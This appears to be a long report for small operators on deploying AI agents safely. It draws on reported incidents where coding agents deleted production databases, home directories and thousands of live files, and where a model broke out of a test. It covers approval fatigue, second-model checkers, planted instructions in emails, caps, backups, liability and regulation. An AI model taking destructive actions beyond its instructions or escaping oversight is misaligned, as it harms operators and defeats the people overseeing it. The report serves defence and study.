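Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a less capable model may have contributed. This is reasonable, because Opus 4.8 wrote the script after taking over a job from another model. But similar accidents have happened without a reported switch. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI employee Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the company investigated a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted the home directory while trying to set up a temporary one. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that earlier in August, Opus 5 deleted a different developer's home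 directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup.

These cases show that stronger or newer models can make this sort of mistake, but not that Fable would have made it here. To find out, someone would have to run the same job many times, with and without the switch, and count the deletions.

It is also unclear why the classifier reacted. 凤凰网 lists file deletion among the sensitive operations that cause a switch, but Anthropic's published refusal categories don't include it. A review that looks for ways to attack code could more easily resemble hacking. Either way, the classifier switched the work to another model without checking the deletion.

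Of the other safeguards, only an approval step could plausibly have stopped the deletion in time, and Guillemot doesn't say what his settings were. He stopped the process once he noticed, but most of the files were already gone. Luckily, many of them were also on GitHub, and OpenAI's Codex helped him piece together others from fragments on the disk.

### What would have stopped each deletion

Four ordinary precautions would have changed these accidents in different ways:

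| Precaution | PocketOS | July database | August home directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Prevents it, if the token can't delete live volumes | Prevents it, if the agent has only a test database | Prevents it, if the agent can't write to the home directory |
| Delayed delete | Makes it reversible | Little use for tables wiped inside a running database | Works only if the script sends files to a recycle bin |
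| Separate backups | Restore the data, however old the copy | Restored much of it | Restore the files |
| Approval step | Probably prevents it | Works only if the approver understands the command | Works only if the approver spots the error in the script |

PocketOS and Railway shared control over the token. Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed, but admitted that the token-creation process made it too easy to choose a broader one. They may mean different kinds of restriction. Abdelwahab describes tokens limited to certain projects or environments, while Crane wanted one that could do nothing but change domains. Even a token restricted to his live project might have let the agent delete the live volume. Customers were still asking for scoped keys after the accident, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume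 delete?*, a forum thread that sungkhum started.

In July, the developer controlled the agent's access. Read-only access would have been safe but would have prevented the repairs he wanted, so a copy of the database would have been more useful. In August, Guillemot could have run the agent under a separate user account. Anthropic also had some control, because the agent was apparently running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. At PocketOS, the harness belonged to Cursor, so Anthropic could do little beyond training the model and screening its traffic.

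Approval steps are less effective when the dangerous action is harder to recognise. Crane would almost certainly have understood a command called "volumeDelete", but few people would find the reused variable in a script they had just asked an AI to write.

Separate backups are the only one of the four safeguards that would have helped in every case without anyone having to foresee the mistake, but they have to be out of the agent's reach. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that in September a Claude Code agent followed folder shortcuts from a test copy back to the originals and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed much of the owner's version history, which was on the same computer. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't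 reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

The hire shop's case is closest to the July case, because its agent has a password for the live database and can destroy data inside it. A delay on deleting whole volumes wouldn't protect individual bookings. The owner controls both the password and the backups.

### The accidents that don't make the news

People report accidents that got past the safeguards but rarely report deletions that the safeguards prevented, so these cases are weak evidence that model restraint and approvals don't work.

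As a made-up example, suppose agents are about to delete the wrong thing 1,000 times in a month. In 990 cases, the model doesn't try to make the deletion. People reject eight of the remaining ten requests, so two deletions go ahead. Model restraint stopped 99% of the mistakes, and human approval stopped 80% of the rest. Someone who reads only the news stories about the two deletions will see that both safeguards failed and may think both are useless. They also can't tell from those stories which safeguard works better.

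Backups have the same problem, because an owner who restores everything in ten minutes has little reason to write a long post about it. The professor's case is an exception, and it may have attracted attention partly because of who he was.

Even real losses can go unnoticed. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume and asked for help on the company's forum. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. PocketOS lost its data through the same gap, whether an agent or a person had sent the command in the earlier case. Yet by Crane's account, Railway's chief executive first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway changed the API after Crane's post, which got more than 6.8 million views.

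The published cases are also mostly about code. Programmers know how to find out what an agent did, and they have an online audience interested in these stories. A shop whose agent refunded sixty customers too much might not notice for a month, and would probably not want to publicize it. The absence of refund accidents from the news is therefore very weak evidence of how common they are.

Many of these gaps carry over into incident databases. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS draws on press reports. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that repeats the 30-hour figure for the outage. Such databases are useful for finding cases, but an operator shouldn't use them to estimate how often agents fail.

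Counts of complaints need similar caution. In *Opus 4.7 Data Loss Crisis*, yurukusa (2026) found more than 20 reports of data loss in the three days after Claude Code made Opus 4.7 its default model. The new model may have been careless, or more people may have been using it or looking for something to blame. Without the number of sessions, we can't compare the new model with the previous one.

OpenAI's statement on GPT-5.6 has the same weakness. OpenAI found that deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. This is consistent with those protections working, but if nine in ten heavy users ran Codex that way, nine in ten accidents would happen with those settings even if the protections made no difference.

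Companies may also miss incidents in their own records. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, says the company began reviewing transcripts of its safety tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would have caught the incidents.

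Better data would start with the number of sessions in which an agent could have deleted something important, broken down by model and by which protections were on. It would include near misses as well as losses. The companies involved could each supply part of this:

- Model providers could count the destructive commands their models proposed and the ones their classifiers or monitors stopped.
- Companies such as Cursor could count how often users rejected a command, and how often an agent ran one without asking.
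- Hosting companies could count deletions that customers reversed. At Railway, each volume that a customer restores after deleting it through the API is a loss that would have been permanent, or close to it, before the change.

Some rejected commands would have been harmless, so someone would need to examine a random sample of them. Wrong refunds would be missing from nearly all of these logs, so researchers would have to ask a random sample of operators to compare the refunds their agents paid with the refunds the agents should have paid.

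## A short review for an operator without a safety team

In each of those deletions, someone could have limited the damage beforehand without predicting what the model would do. A small operator can plan the same way, by working out what its agent can do and making sure it could recover from the worst of it. One developer could do this for a simple agent in about a day. The times below are guesses for the hire shop.

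1. List every action the agent can take (30 minutes).
2. Mark each one with its worst loss and whether the shop can undo it (30 minutes).
3. Remove permissions the agent doesn't need (1 hour).
4. Cap amounts and delay deletions in the shop's own code (2 hours).
5. Decide which actions wait for a person (45 minutes).
6. Test the agent on copies of the mailbox and the database (90 minutes).
7. Switch on the provider's optional protections (30 minutes).
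8. Name the person who gets the alerts (15 minutes).
9. Rehearse stopping the agent and restoring the data (1 hour).

The order saves work, because nobody has to cap, test or approve an action that the agent can no longer take.

### Pricing the worst night

The list should cover what each password and key allows, as well as what each tool is for. The blank booking number showed why.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop keeps £12,000 with its payment company, has 600 future bookings worth £60 each, and holds records on 5,000 customers. On a normal day it makes six refunds and 30 changes to bookings. The owner guesses that if the shop lost every booking, a quarter of those hires would never happen, which would cost £9,000.

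| What the agent could do | Worst night before | Can the shop undo it? | New limit | Worst night after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund money | £12,000 | Only if customers pay it back | £100 per booking, ten refunds in any 24 hours | £1,000 |
| Change or delete bookings | £9,000 | Not without a backup | One booking per call, 40 changes in any 24 hours, hourly backups | £2,400 if nobody reverses the changes |
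| Write to customers | Bad emails to 5,000 people | No | Replies to the sender only, 250 in any 24 hours | 250 bad replies |
| Reveal customers' details | 5,000 records sent to a stranger | No | Lookups find only bookings under the sender's address | Details go only to the address on the booking |

The worst-case loss in one night falls from £21,000 to £3,400. The last row holds even if a stranger forges a customer's email address, because the reply goes to the real customer as long as the email tool ignores any different reply-to address.

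The operator can set some of these limits by removing permissions. The agent gets its own database login, which can read and change bookings but can't delete them. Its deletion tool only marks a booking as deleted, and a separate program that the agent can't reach removes marked bookings after seven days.

### Making the refund cap hold

Ten refunds of at most £100 come to £1,000, whatever the model does. That is true only if the code leaves no way around the limit:

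- The agent has no other route to the payment key and can't edit the count of refunds.
- The harness counts each attempt before it contacts the payment company, so a refund that seems to fail but goes through still uses up one of the ten.
- If the harness handles several emails at once, it checks and updates the count for one refund at a time. Otherwise two emails could both find nine refunds on record and both go ahead.
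- The limit covers any 24 hours. A count that resets at midnight would allow ten refunds before midnight and ten after, or £2,000 in one night.

The loss also depends on how soon somebody notices. Over a three-day weekend, the agent could pay out £3,000 without breaking the daily limit. The shop could set the refund tool to switch off when it reaches the limit and stay off until a person turns it on again. But a fault that causes nine wrong refunds a day would never reach the limit, so someone still has to compare the refunds with the bookings each morning.

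Past refunds are a good guide for setting the cap. If the shop's busiest day in the last three months had nine refunds, a limit of ten will rarely block a legitimate one.

### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

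The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the hire shop's owner. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check. Still, the drop over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people who were more like a shop owner, in that none worked in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones.

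Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because this one reviewed only the actions covered by its own "ask" rules, and some participants joined after random assignment had ended. Some may also have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it. Still, "ask" is evidently a weak safeguard that people choose easily. Before choosing it for any action, the shop should consider whether "yes, up to a cap" or "never" would do.

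People approve fewer unsafe requests when the approval prompt gives them more context. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Those who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe ones. Those who saw the user's original restriction, the exact action, the steps behind it and a sentence on the combined effect approved 24%, but they took 33 seconds per decision instead of 16 and refused 14% of harmless requests instead of 8%. A plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The difference between the log and the fuller design may be due to chance, so most of the benefit seems to come from simply showing the relevant facts.

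### Which actions should wait for a person

The hire shop might hold refunds above £100, cancellations made by the shop, and anything about damage or legal rights for the owner to review. If that comes to four requests a day, at half a minute each, the owner can review them all in two minutes. Overnight requests wait, and the harness sends the customer a fixed message promising an answer by ten o'clock.

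A useful request would read: "Refund £140 to R. Patel for booking 4471? Patel paid £140 and has had no refund so far. Patel cancelled two hours before collection. The shop gives a full refund only with 24 hours' notice." The harness should take these facts from the database, because the agent's own account may contain the mistake the owner needs to catch.

For a large job, it is better to approve the whole plan once than to approve each step separately. If a van breaks down and 60 customers are due £10 each, the owner expects to refund £600. The owner would immediately notice a mistake in a request for 60 refunds totalling £4,800, but might miss it in the thirtieth separate request for £80. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

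User approval fails when requests are frequent or hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, typically showing a command but not what it would do.

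A long run of approvals is also a poor reason to give the agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills people need to supervise it. An owner who hasn't handled a refund for six months may no longer recognize an unusual one, so the shop's staff should keep answering some of these emails themselves.

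### A second model as the approver

Claude Code's auto mode has a second model check risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, followed by slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approving, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions.

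In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so having a tired person review what auto mode let through would have stopped almost none of them.

The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. It missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. It blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake.

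How a flag is handled also matters. In one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the assistant's actions and referred all seven unrequested ones to the participant. Participants approved 46% of them. If a checker at the hire shop flags a refund, the harness should hold the refund until morning and show it to the owner with the facts attached, rather than send a yes-or-no prompt at midnight.

Auto mode is part of Claude Code, so the shop would have to build its own version by sending an extra model request to check each refund before paying it. At 4 cents a request, checking ten refunds a day would cost 40 cents. The request should include the refund rules, the booking and the proposed payment. If it also includes the customer's email, an instruction planted there could mislead the model, but without the email the model can't check whether the customer asked for a refund. Ordinary code can do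 much of the checking more reliably, such as confirming that the sender made the booking and that the refund is no more than they paid.

A checker that only reads a command can also miss what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that runs each command in an isolated copy of the environment, inspects the effects, and then keeps or reverses them. On tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with this checker, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems.

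The shop can use the same idea for its bookings. Most databases can make a change provisionally, report how many records it affected, and cancel it. The harness can cancel any change that affects more than one booking, so that a blank booking number does no damage. This takes only a few lines of code. Refunds can't work this way, because the money leaves the shop.

A small operator should rely on caps and simple checks in code, treat a second model as an extra safeguard, and reserve human review for the few decisions a day that need it.

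### How many test emails are enough

Suppose the agent handles 100 test emails without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 3%, the chance of that result would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The result is good evidence that the rate is below about 3%, but it doesn't rule out 2%. As a rule of thumb, when no test fails, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

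| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Failures at 200 emails a day | Cost at 40 cents per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 a day | $12 |
| 100 | 3% | 6 a day | $40 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day | $120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five days | $1,200 |

One failure in 100 tests raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 4.7%. After fixing the fault, the developer should test the agent on new emails, because its instructions have now been adjusted to fit the old ones.

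The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. A hundred versions of the floor-sander email would mostly test one situation a hundred times. The developer should draw a hundred emails at random from the past few months and run them through the agent with a copy of the database, a test payment account and a mailbox that can't send. A short program can compare the agent's refunds and booking changes with what staff did at the time, so the developer only has to read the mismatches and a sample of replies.

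The shop also needs a separate set of perhaps 30 awkward emails, with hidden instructions, shared names and bookings that don't exist. These help find faults but don't count towards the failure rate. The rate also doesn't apply to an attacker, who keeps trying until something works.

Tests of this kind can't establish that a disaster is rare enough. The shop's agent handles 73,000 emails a year, so the developer would need about 219,000 clean tests, costing nearly $88,000, to be 95% confident that the agent would wipe the database less than once a year. The developer could instead remove the agent's permission to delete, which takes an hour.

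### Alerts, stopping and restoring

The provider's settings come next. The shop expects to spend about $2,400 a month on the model, so a hard limit of $3,000 would leave some room. The developer should also turn on any monitoring alerts and send a safety identifier for each customer.

Alerts need one named person to handle them and a substitute for holidays. They should go to an address that the agent doesn't answer, and each alert should automatically stop the agent from making refunds or deletions.

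For the rehearsal, the developer starts a run of fake refunds on the test copy, then phones the owner at home and asks them to stop it. The first attempt might take 25 minutes because the off switch works only from the shop's computer. Once the developer adds a link that opens on a phone, stopping the run might take two minutes. The owner should also practise cancelling the payment key with the payment company, in case the fault is in the shop's own server.

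To practice restoring the data, the developer loads the latest backup into an empty database, counts the bookings and notes how long the restore took. Finally, the developer logs in with the agent's password and tries to delete the backup, which should fail.

### How this compares with official and provider guidance

Most of these steps also appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with other cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, give the agent as few privileges as possible, test it in a sandbox and require approval for high-impact actions. The procedure above leaves out likelihood because a small operator can't reliably estimate how often a rare failure will happen.

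The guidance also says that the designer or operator, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An instruction such as "ask me if you're unsure" breaks this rule.

One of its recommendations, increasing the agent's freedom in stages, would take longer than a day but is worth adding. The hire shop could hold every refund for the first week, then release those up to £30, and later up to £100. Other recommendations, such as cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, are beyond most small teams.

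Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. The advice warns organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It also recommends short-lived credentials, a named person responsible for the agent, and the ability to halt the agent immediately. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, recommends limiting an agent's access and testing the agent before deployment.

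The evidence on fatigue weighs against OpenAI's advice to approve every call to connected tools. Approving the hire shop's 800 daily calls at 33 seconds each would take more than seven hours. OpenAI's more useful suggestion, in its general checklist, is to give users an easy way to report problems to a human. A complaint emailed to the shop would go to the agent that caused the problem, so each of the agent's replies should include a phone number.

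### Which changes call for retesting

Test results can go out of date within weeks. When Anthropic compared auto mode with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. Default settings can change too. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code customers in August 2026 and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow.

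| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, its reasoning setting or its fallback model | All the tests |
| The agent's instructions or the shop's refund rules | All the tests, with new examples of the changed rule |
| A new tool, password or permission | The whole procedure for that tool, then all the tests |
| The provider's safeguards, defaults or API | Provider settings, a test alert, and how the harness handles refusals |
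| The payment company's or database host's software | The caps, the off switch and a restore |
| The person who gets the alerts | A test alert and a rehearsed stop |
| An accident or a near miss | All the tests, with that case added |
| Nothing for three months | All the tests and a restore |

If the provider offers a fixed version of the model, the shop should use it so that the model changes only when the developer is ready to test.

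Failure counts don't always show which model is better. If the old model made no mistakes in 100 emails and the new one makes three, there is about a one-in-eight chance of the new model doing that much worse even if the two are equally good. The developer learns more by reading the three emails, because one refund to the wrong person matters more than three clumsy apologies.

### When a day's review isn't enough

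The hire shop can accept losing £3,400 on its worst night because the loss wouldn't close the business and nobody would get hurt. If its reserves were £2,000, it would have to lower the caps or stop the agent from handling money.

An operator should pay for an outside review if a mistake could seriously harm other people, or if the agent handles sensitive records, writes and runs its own code, or needs an administrator's password. In these cases one developer is unlikely to list everything the agent could do, and the procedure depends on that list being complete. A clinic whose agent reads patients' messages needs an outside review even if the agent never spends money.

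An agent shouldn't be deployed if the operator can't cap or reverse the worst loss it could cause, or if nobody can stop it before that loss happens. More testing won't fix either problem. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access or decision-making authority.

A repetitive task may not need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering other solutions, including dropping low-value processes. The hire shop could put a cancellation link in every booking confirmation and use ordinary code to refund customers who give 24 hours' notice. If that handled four of the six daily refunds, staff could make the other two by hand, and the agent could answer emails without access to money.

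## Who is responsible when an agent does harm

Suppose the hire shop skips its review, and the agent refunds the whole £12,000 in the payment account to people who weren't owed it. Under the providers' standard contracts, the company running the model almost certainly doesn't have to cover any of the loss, even if the owner feels it should.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must judge when a person should review the model's output before it is used. The customer must also warn its users that factual claims in the output may be wrong. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise accurate output, so if a customer's agent issues a wrong refund, Anthropic probably hasn't breached the contract.

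The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, which was replaced in January 2026, similarly made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which apply alongside the agreement, now include a clause on agents. Customers are responsible for what the agents do, must supervise them in proportion to the possible consequences, and must promptly report payment errors to their bank or payment company. ConductAtlas dates these duties to 30 September 2026. The clause covers OpenAI's own always-on agents, called dots, and "related agentic features", so it may not apply to an agent that an operator builds on the API.

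Another clause in the same terms does apply to API customers and requires them to follow the API's documentation. Much of OpenAI's advice on approvals and confirmation policies is in its developer guides. The clause doesn't obviously turn that advice into an obligation, but an operator who ignored it might have a weaker argument in a dispute.

Google's terms for the Gemini API give the developer sole responsibility for actions and tasks, according to ConductAtlas. An archived version of Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* likewise makes the customer responsible for all actions its agents perform.

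### What a provider would pay

If the shop proved a breach, Anthropic's terms would exclude damages for lost profits, revenue and data, and cap other damages at the fees the shop had paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes the same cap in OpenAI's January 2026 agreement, which also excludes lost profits.

The cap depends on what the customer spends, which has little to do with the harm its agent can cause. At $2,400 a month, the hire shop would have a cap of about $29,000 after a year. If the accident happened two weeks after launch, the cap would be about $1,100. With GPT-6.2 Sol, at $16 a day, the cap would be below $6,000 after a year, though the agent could empty the same payment account.

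This is roughly how Anthropic's standard terms would treat different losses:

| Loss | Who is likely to bear it |
|---|---|
| £12,000 of wrong refunds | The operator, unless it proves a breach; any award is capped |
| £9,000 of hires lost after a deletion | The operator, because the terms exclude lost revenue and data |
| Losses after Anthropic suspends the account | The operator |
| A copyright claim over a reply the agent wrote | Anthropic, with exceptions |
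| A claim against Anthropic because an operator broke the usage policy | The operator, with no cap |

The last two rows concern indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of somebody else's legal claim. Anthropic's and OpenAI's indemnities for API customers cover intellectual property, so they wouldn't help with a refund or a deleted booking. OpenAI's indemnity for output lapses if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. That gives operators a financial reason to leave the features on, but only for claims about copyright and similar rights.

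A small operator could owe far more under the indemnity it gives a provider than it could ever recover. Suppose the letting agency rejects applicants without anyone reviewing the decisions, in breach of Anthropic's usage policy, and one of them sues Anthropic. The agency would generally have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement went further and made the customer cover third-party claims related to its application, even if the customer had broken no rule.

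OpenAI's liability cap has exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). Anthropic's terms don't list these exceptions, but they apply the cap only as far as the law allows. Large customers can get better terms. The US government's version of the OpenAI agreement, approved in April 2026, drops the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and lifts the cap for injury or death caused by negligence.

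The hire shop would have to accept the provider's standard contract. If it used Claude, a dispute not settled within 45 days would go to a single arbitrator in Dublin, under Irish law. Few owners would go to arbitration over £4,200 of mistaken refunds.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on them, and deployers who use those systems. The hire shop built its agent and also uses it, so it could be both a system provider and a deployer. The Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, so a British shop near the Irish border, with customers on both sides, couldn't assume it was exempt.

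Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). These include those used as safety components of certain regulated products and those intended for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that refunds floor-sander rentals wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that decides college admissions would.

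The provider of the admissions agent would have to manage risk continuously and make the system accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. These duties come much closer to requiring a safety review than the model providers' usage policies do, but EU lawmakers have delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

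An operator also takes on these duties if it adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, because the law treats it as the system's provider. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the operator access for testing. But the original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. An operator that adapts it anyway would have all the duties of a provider but much less information about the system.

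Companies behind the most capable models have duties of their own. The EU's voluntary code of practice offers them a way to comply. It requires them to assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also requires them to test the model as part of an agent with tools. These rules address harm on a far larger scale than a small shop's lost bookings.

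Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to agents because it assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable and each company's role is clear. The hire shop could change both the risks and the roles in an afternoon by adding a tool. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that "accuracy" means much for tasks with no single correct answer, such as allocating scarce housing assistance. This criticism applies less to refunds, where the shop can usually check a payment against its own rules.

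### Claims by people outside the contract

A liability cap in a contract between the shop and its provider doesn't bind a customer who never signed it. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an individual harmed by a defect can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data that the person didn't use professionally.

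If a defective agent wiped somebody's family photographs, they might therefore have a claim against its maker. The directive protects individuals and excludes professional data, so the hire shop couldn't use it to recover the value of its booking database. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer who never received her £80 would have to rely on her contract with the shop.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers both providers and operators. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that someone else was at fault, so the rule doesn't settle how they should divide the loss.

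California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 concern the duties of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. An operator doesn't become a frontier developer by calling one of those models through an API. The laws may make the underlying model safer, but they don't require the operator to review its agent.

### One improvement for every customer

Providers can protect thousands of operators at once. For example, an operator who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would get a model far less prone to unauthorised transactions without writing a new safeguard. Providers also have far more expertise and money than a five-person company.

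Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it is more reliable to stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data or producing prohibited content than to ask every developer to build the same protection. But those outputs are usually wrong whoever the customer is, whereas an £80 refund is right for one booking and wrong for another. To judge refunds, a provider would need to read more of its customers' business records, and it would still make mistakes.

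False alarms would be a serious problem at that scale. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 small operators, each handling 200 emails a day, and one email in 100,000 would cause an accident. The check holds all of those emails for the operator's approval, but also holds one harmless email in 1,000. Each day it would catch 200 accidents and interrupt about 20,000 harmless emails. A typical operator would get a false alarm every five days and a correct one every 500 days. After a hundred false alarms, many operators would approve the next request without reading it.

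If providers checked only the riskiest actions, they would raise fewer false alarms and read fewer private messages. Operators could choose whether a flagged action triggers an alert or is stopped. This seems reasonable to ask of providers, but they still wouldn't know which of the customers named Mr Patel should get the refund.

### What only the operator knows

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) puts ultimate responsibility on the agent's owner. The argument draws on promise theory, which models actors as independent and able to make promises only about their own behaviour. A model provider can offer an answer, but whoever receives it decides whether to act on it.

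This fits the hire shop's case quite well. The model generated the refund requests, but the shop's harness held the payment key and sent the money. Only the shop could have known that the key had no payment limit and that the account held £12,000.

Even a provider that tests an agent in one workplace may learn little about how it will behave in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's offices much better after improvements to the model and its oversight. But at the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

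The difficulty with Burgess's argument is that an operator can refuse a bad answer only if it recognises one, and the hire shop uses an agent so that nobody has to read every answer. Gardhouse and colleagues point to American experience with software companies that passed risk management on to their users, which can work badly when users have little practical control. Burgess also gives end users the final responsibility for choosing to use the service. That is hard to apply to the woman who hired the floor sander, since she only emailed a shop.

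Burgess accepts that negligence can shift the blame. If a provider knew that its model often split refunds to get around limits, and didn't tell its customers, it would be hard to blame the shop alone. A sensible division would make operators responsible for permissions and providers for disclosing how each model fails. OpenAI's published workplace tests are a good example of this disclosure, though they don't cover all of its cheaper models.

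Burgess imagines the law treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and eventually as a responsible individual. For now, holding the agent itself responsible would do little for anyone who is owed money, because the agent has no money.

### Safe defaults in harnesses and infrastructure

Some protections belong with the companies whose software the agent uses, rather than with the model provider or the operator. For example, Railway added a delay to API deletions after the PocketOS accident, and Prisma plans to remove its shadow database. The company that writes a deletion function knows what the function deletes, so it can add a delay without reading anyone's emails or guessing why a model called it.

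Makers of agent software sometimes leave safeguards to their users. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM Research team's tests of a platform for building and publishing agents. The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before deploying agents. The platform's hosting was also poorly isolated, which users could hardly have fixed. The team behind another product argued that a user who asked its coding assistant to look at an issue had consented to everything the assistant then did.

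A customer who assumes the platform is already safe won't add the missing safeguards. Safe defaults would protect that customer and take less work than having every customer build the same safeguards.

The main objection is that defaults inconvenience customers. A 48-hour delay is a nuisance for a developer who creates and deletes test databases all day, and it may be a legal problem for a company that has to erase someone's data quickly. Customers would turn off the delay or choose a less cautious host. The host can meet most of this objection by letting a person turn off the delay from the dashboard but not with an agent's key.

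Defaults in a commercial harness wouldn't help the hire shop, because it wrote its own harness. But the shop still relies on a payment company. If that company's new payment keys allowed only ten refunds a day, of up to £100 each, until the owner raised the limit, the agent could refund at most £1,000 a day, even if the owner knew nothing about safety reviews.

### Reviews required by law or by an insurer

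The hire shop has good reason to be careful, because it would lose its own money. The letting agency has less reason, because skipping human review saves it staff time and most of the harm falls on rejected applicants. This is the best argument for a legal duty, and the EU accepts it for uses it classifies as high-risk.

A broad duty to get an outside review would be expensive for small firms. Suppose a review costs £5,000. With the caps in place, the most the hire shop could lose in a night is £3,400, which is less than the fee. A large company would hardly notice the fee. But exempting all small firms would be a mistake, because a five-person clinic can seriously harm its patients. The duty should depend on what the agent could do to other people, and a shop that can show a reliable limit on its losses should be allowed to do its own review.

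Insurers could make finer distinctions by charging shops different prices. A shop that caps refunds and has tested its backup by restoring it might pay less than one that has done neither. But to set those prices, an insurer has to know how often agents fail. If one such shop in 100 loses £10,000 in a year, the expected loss is £100 per shop, but if one in five does, it is £2,000. Insurers can't tell from published accident reports which figure is closer.

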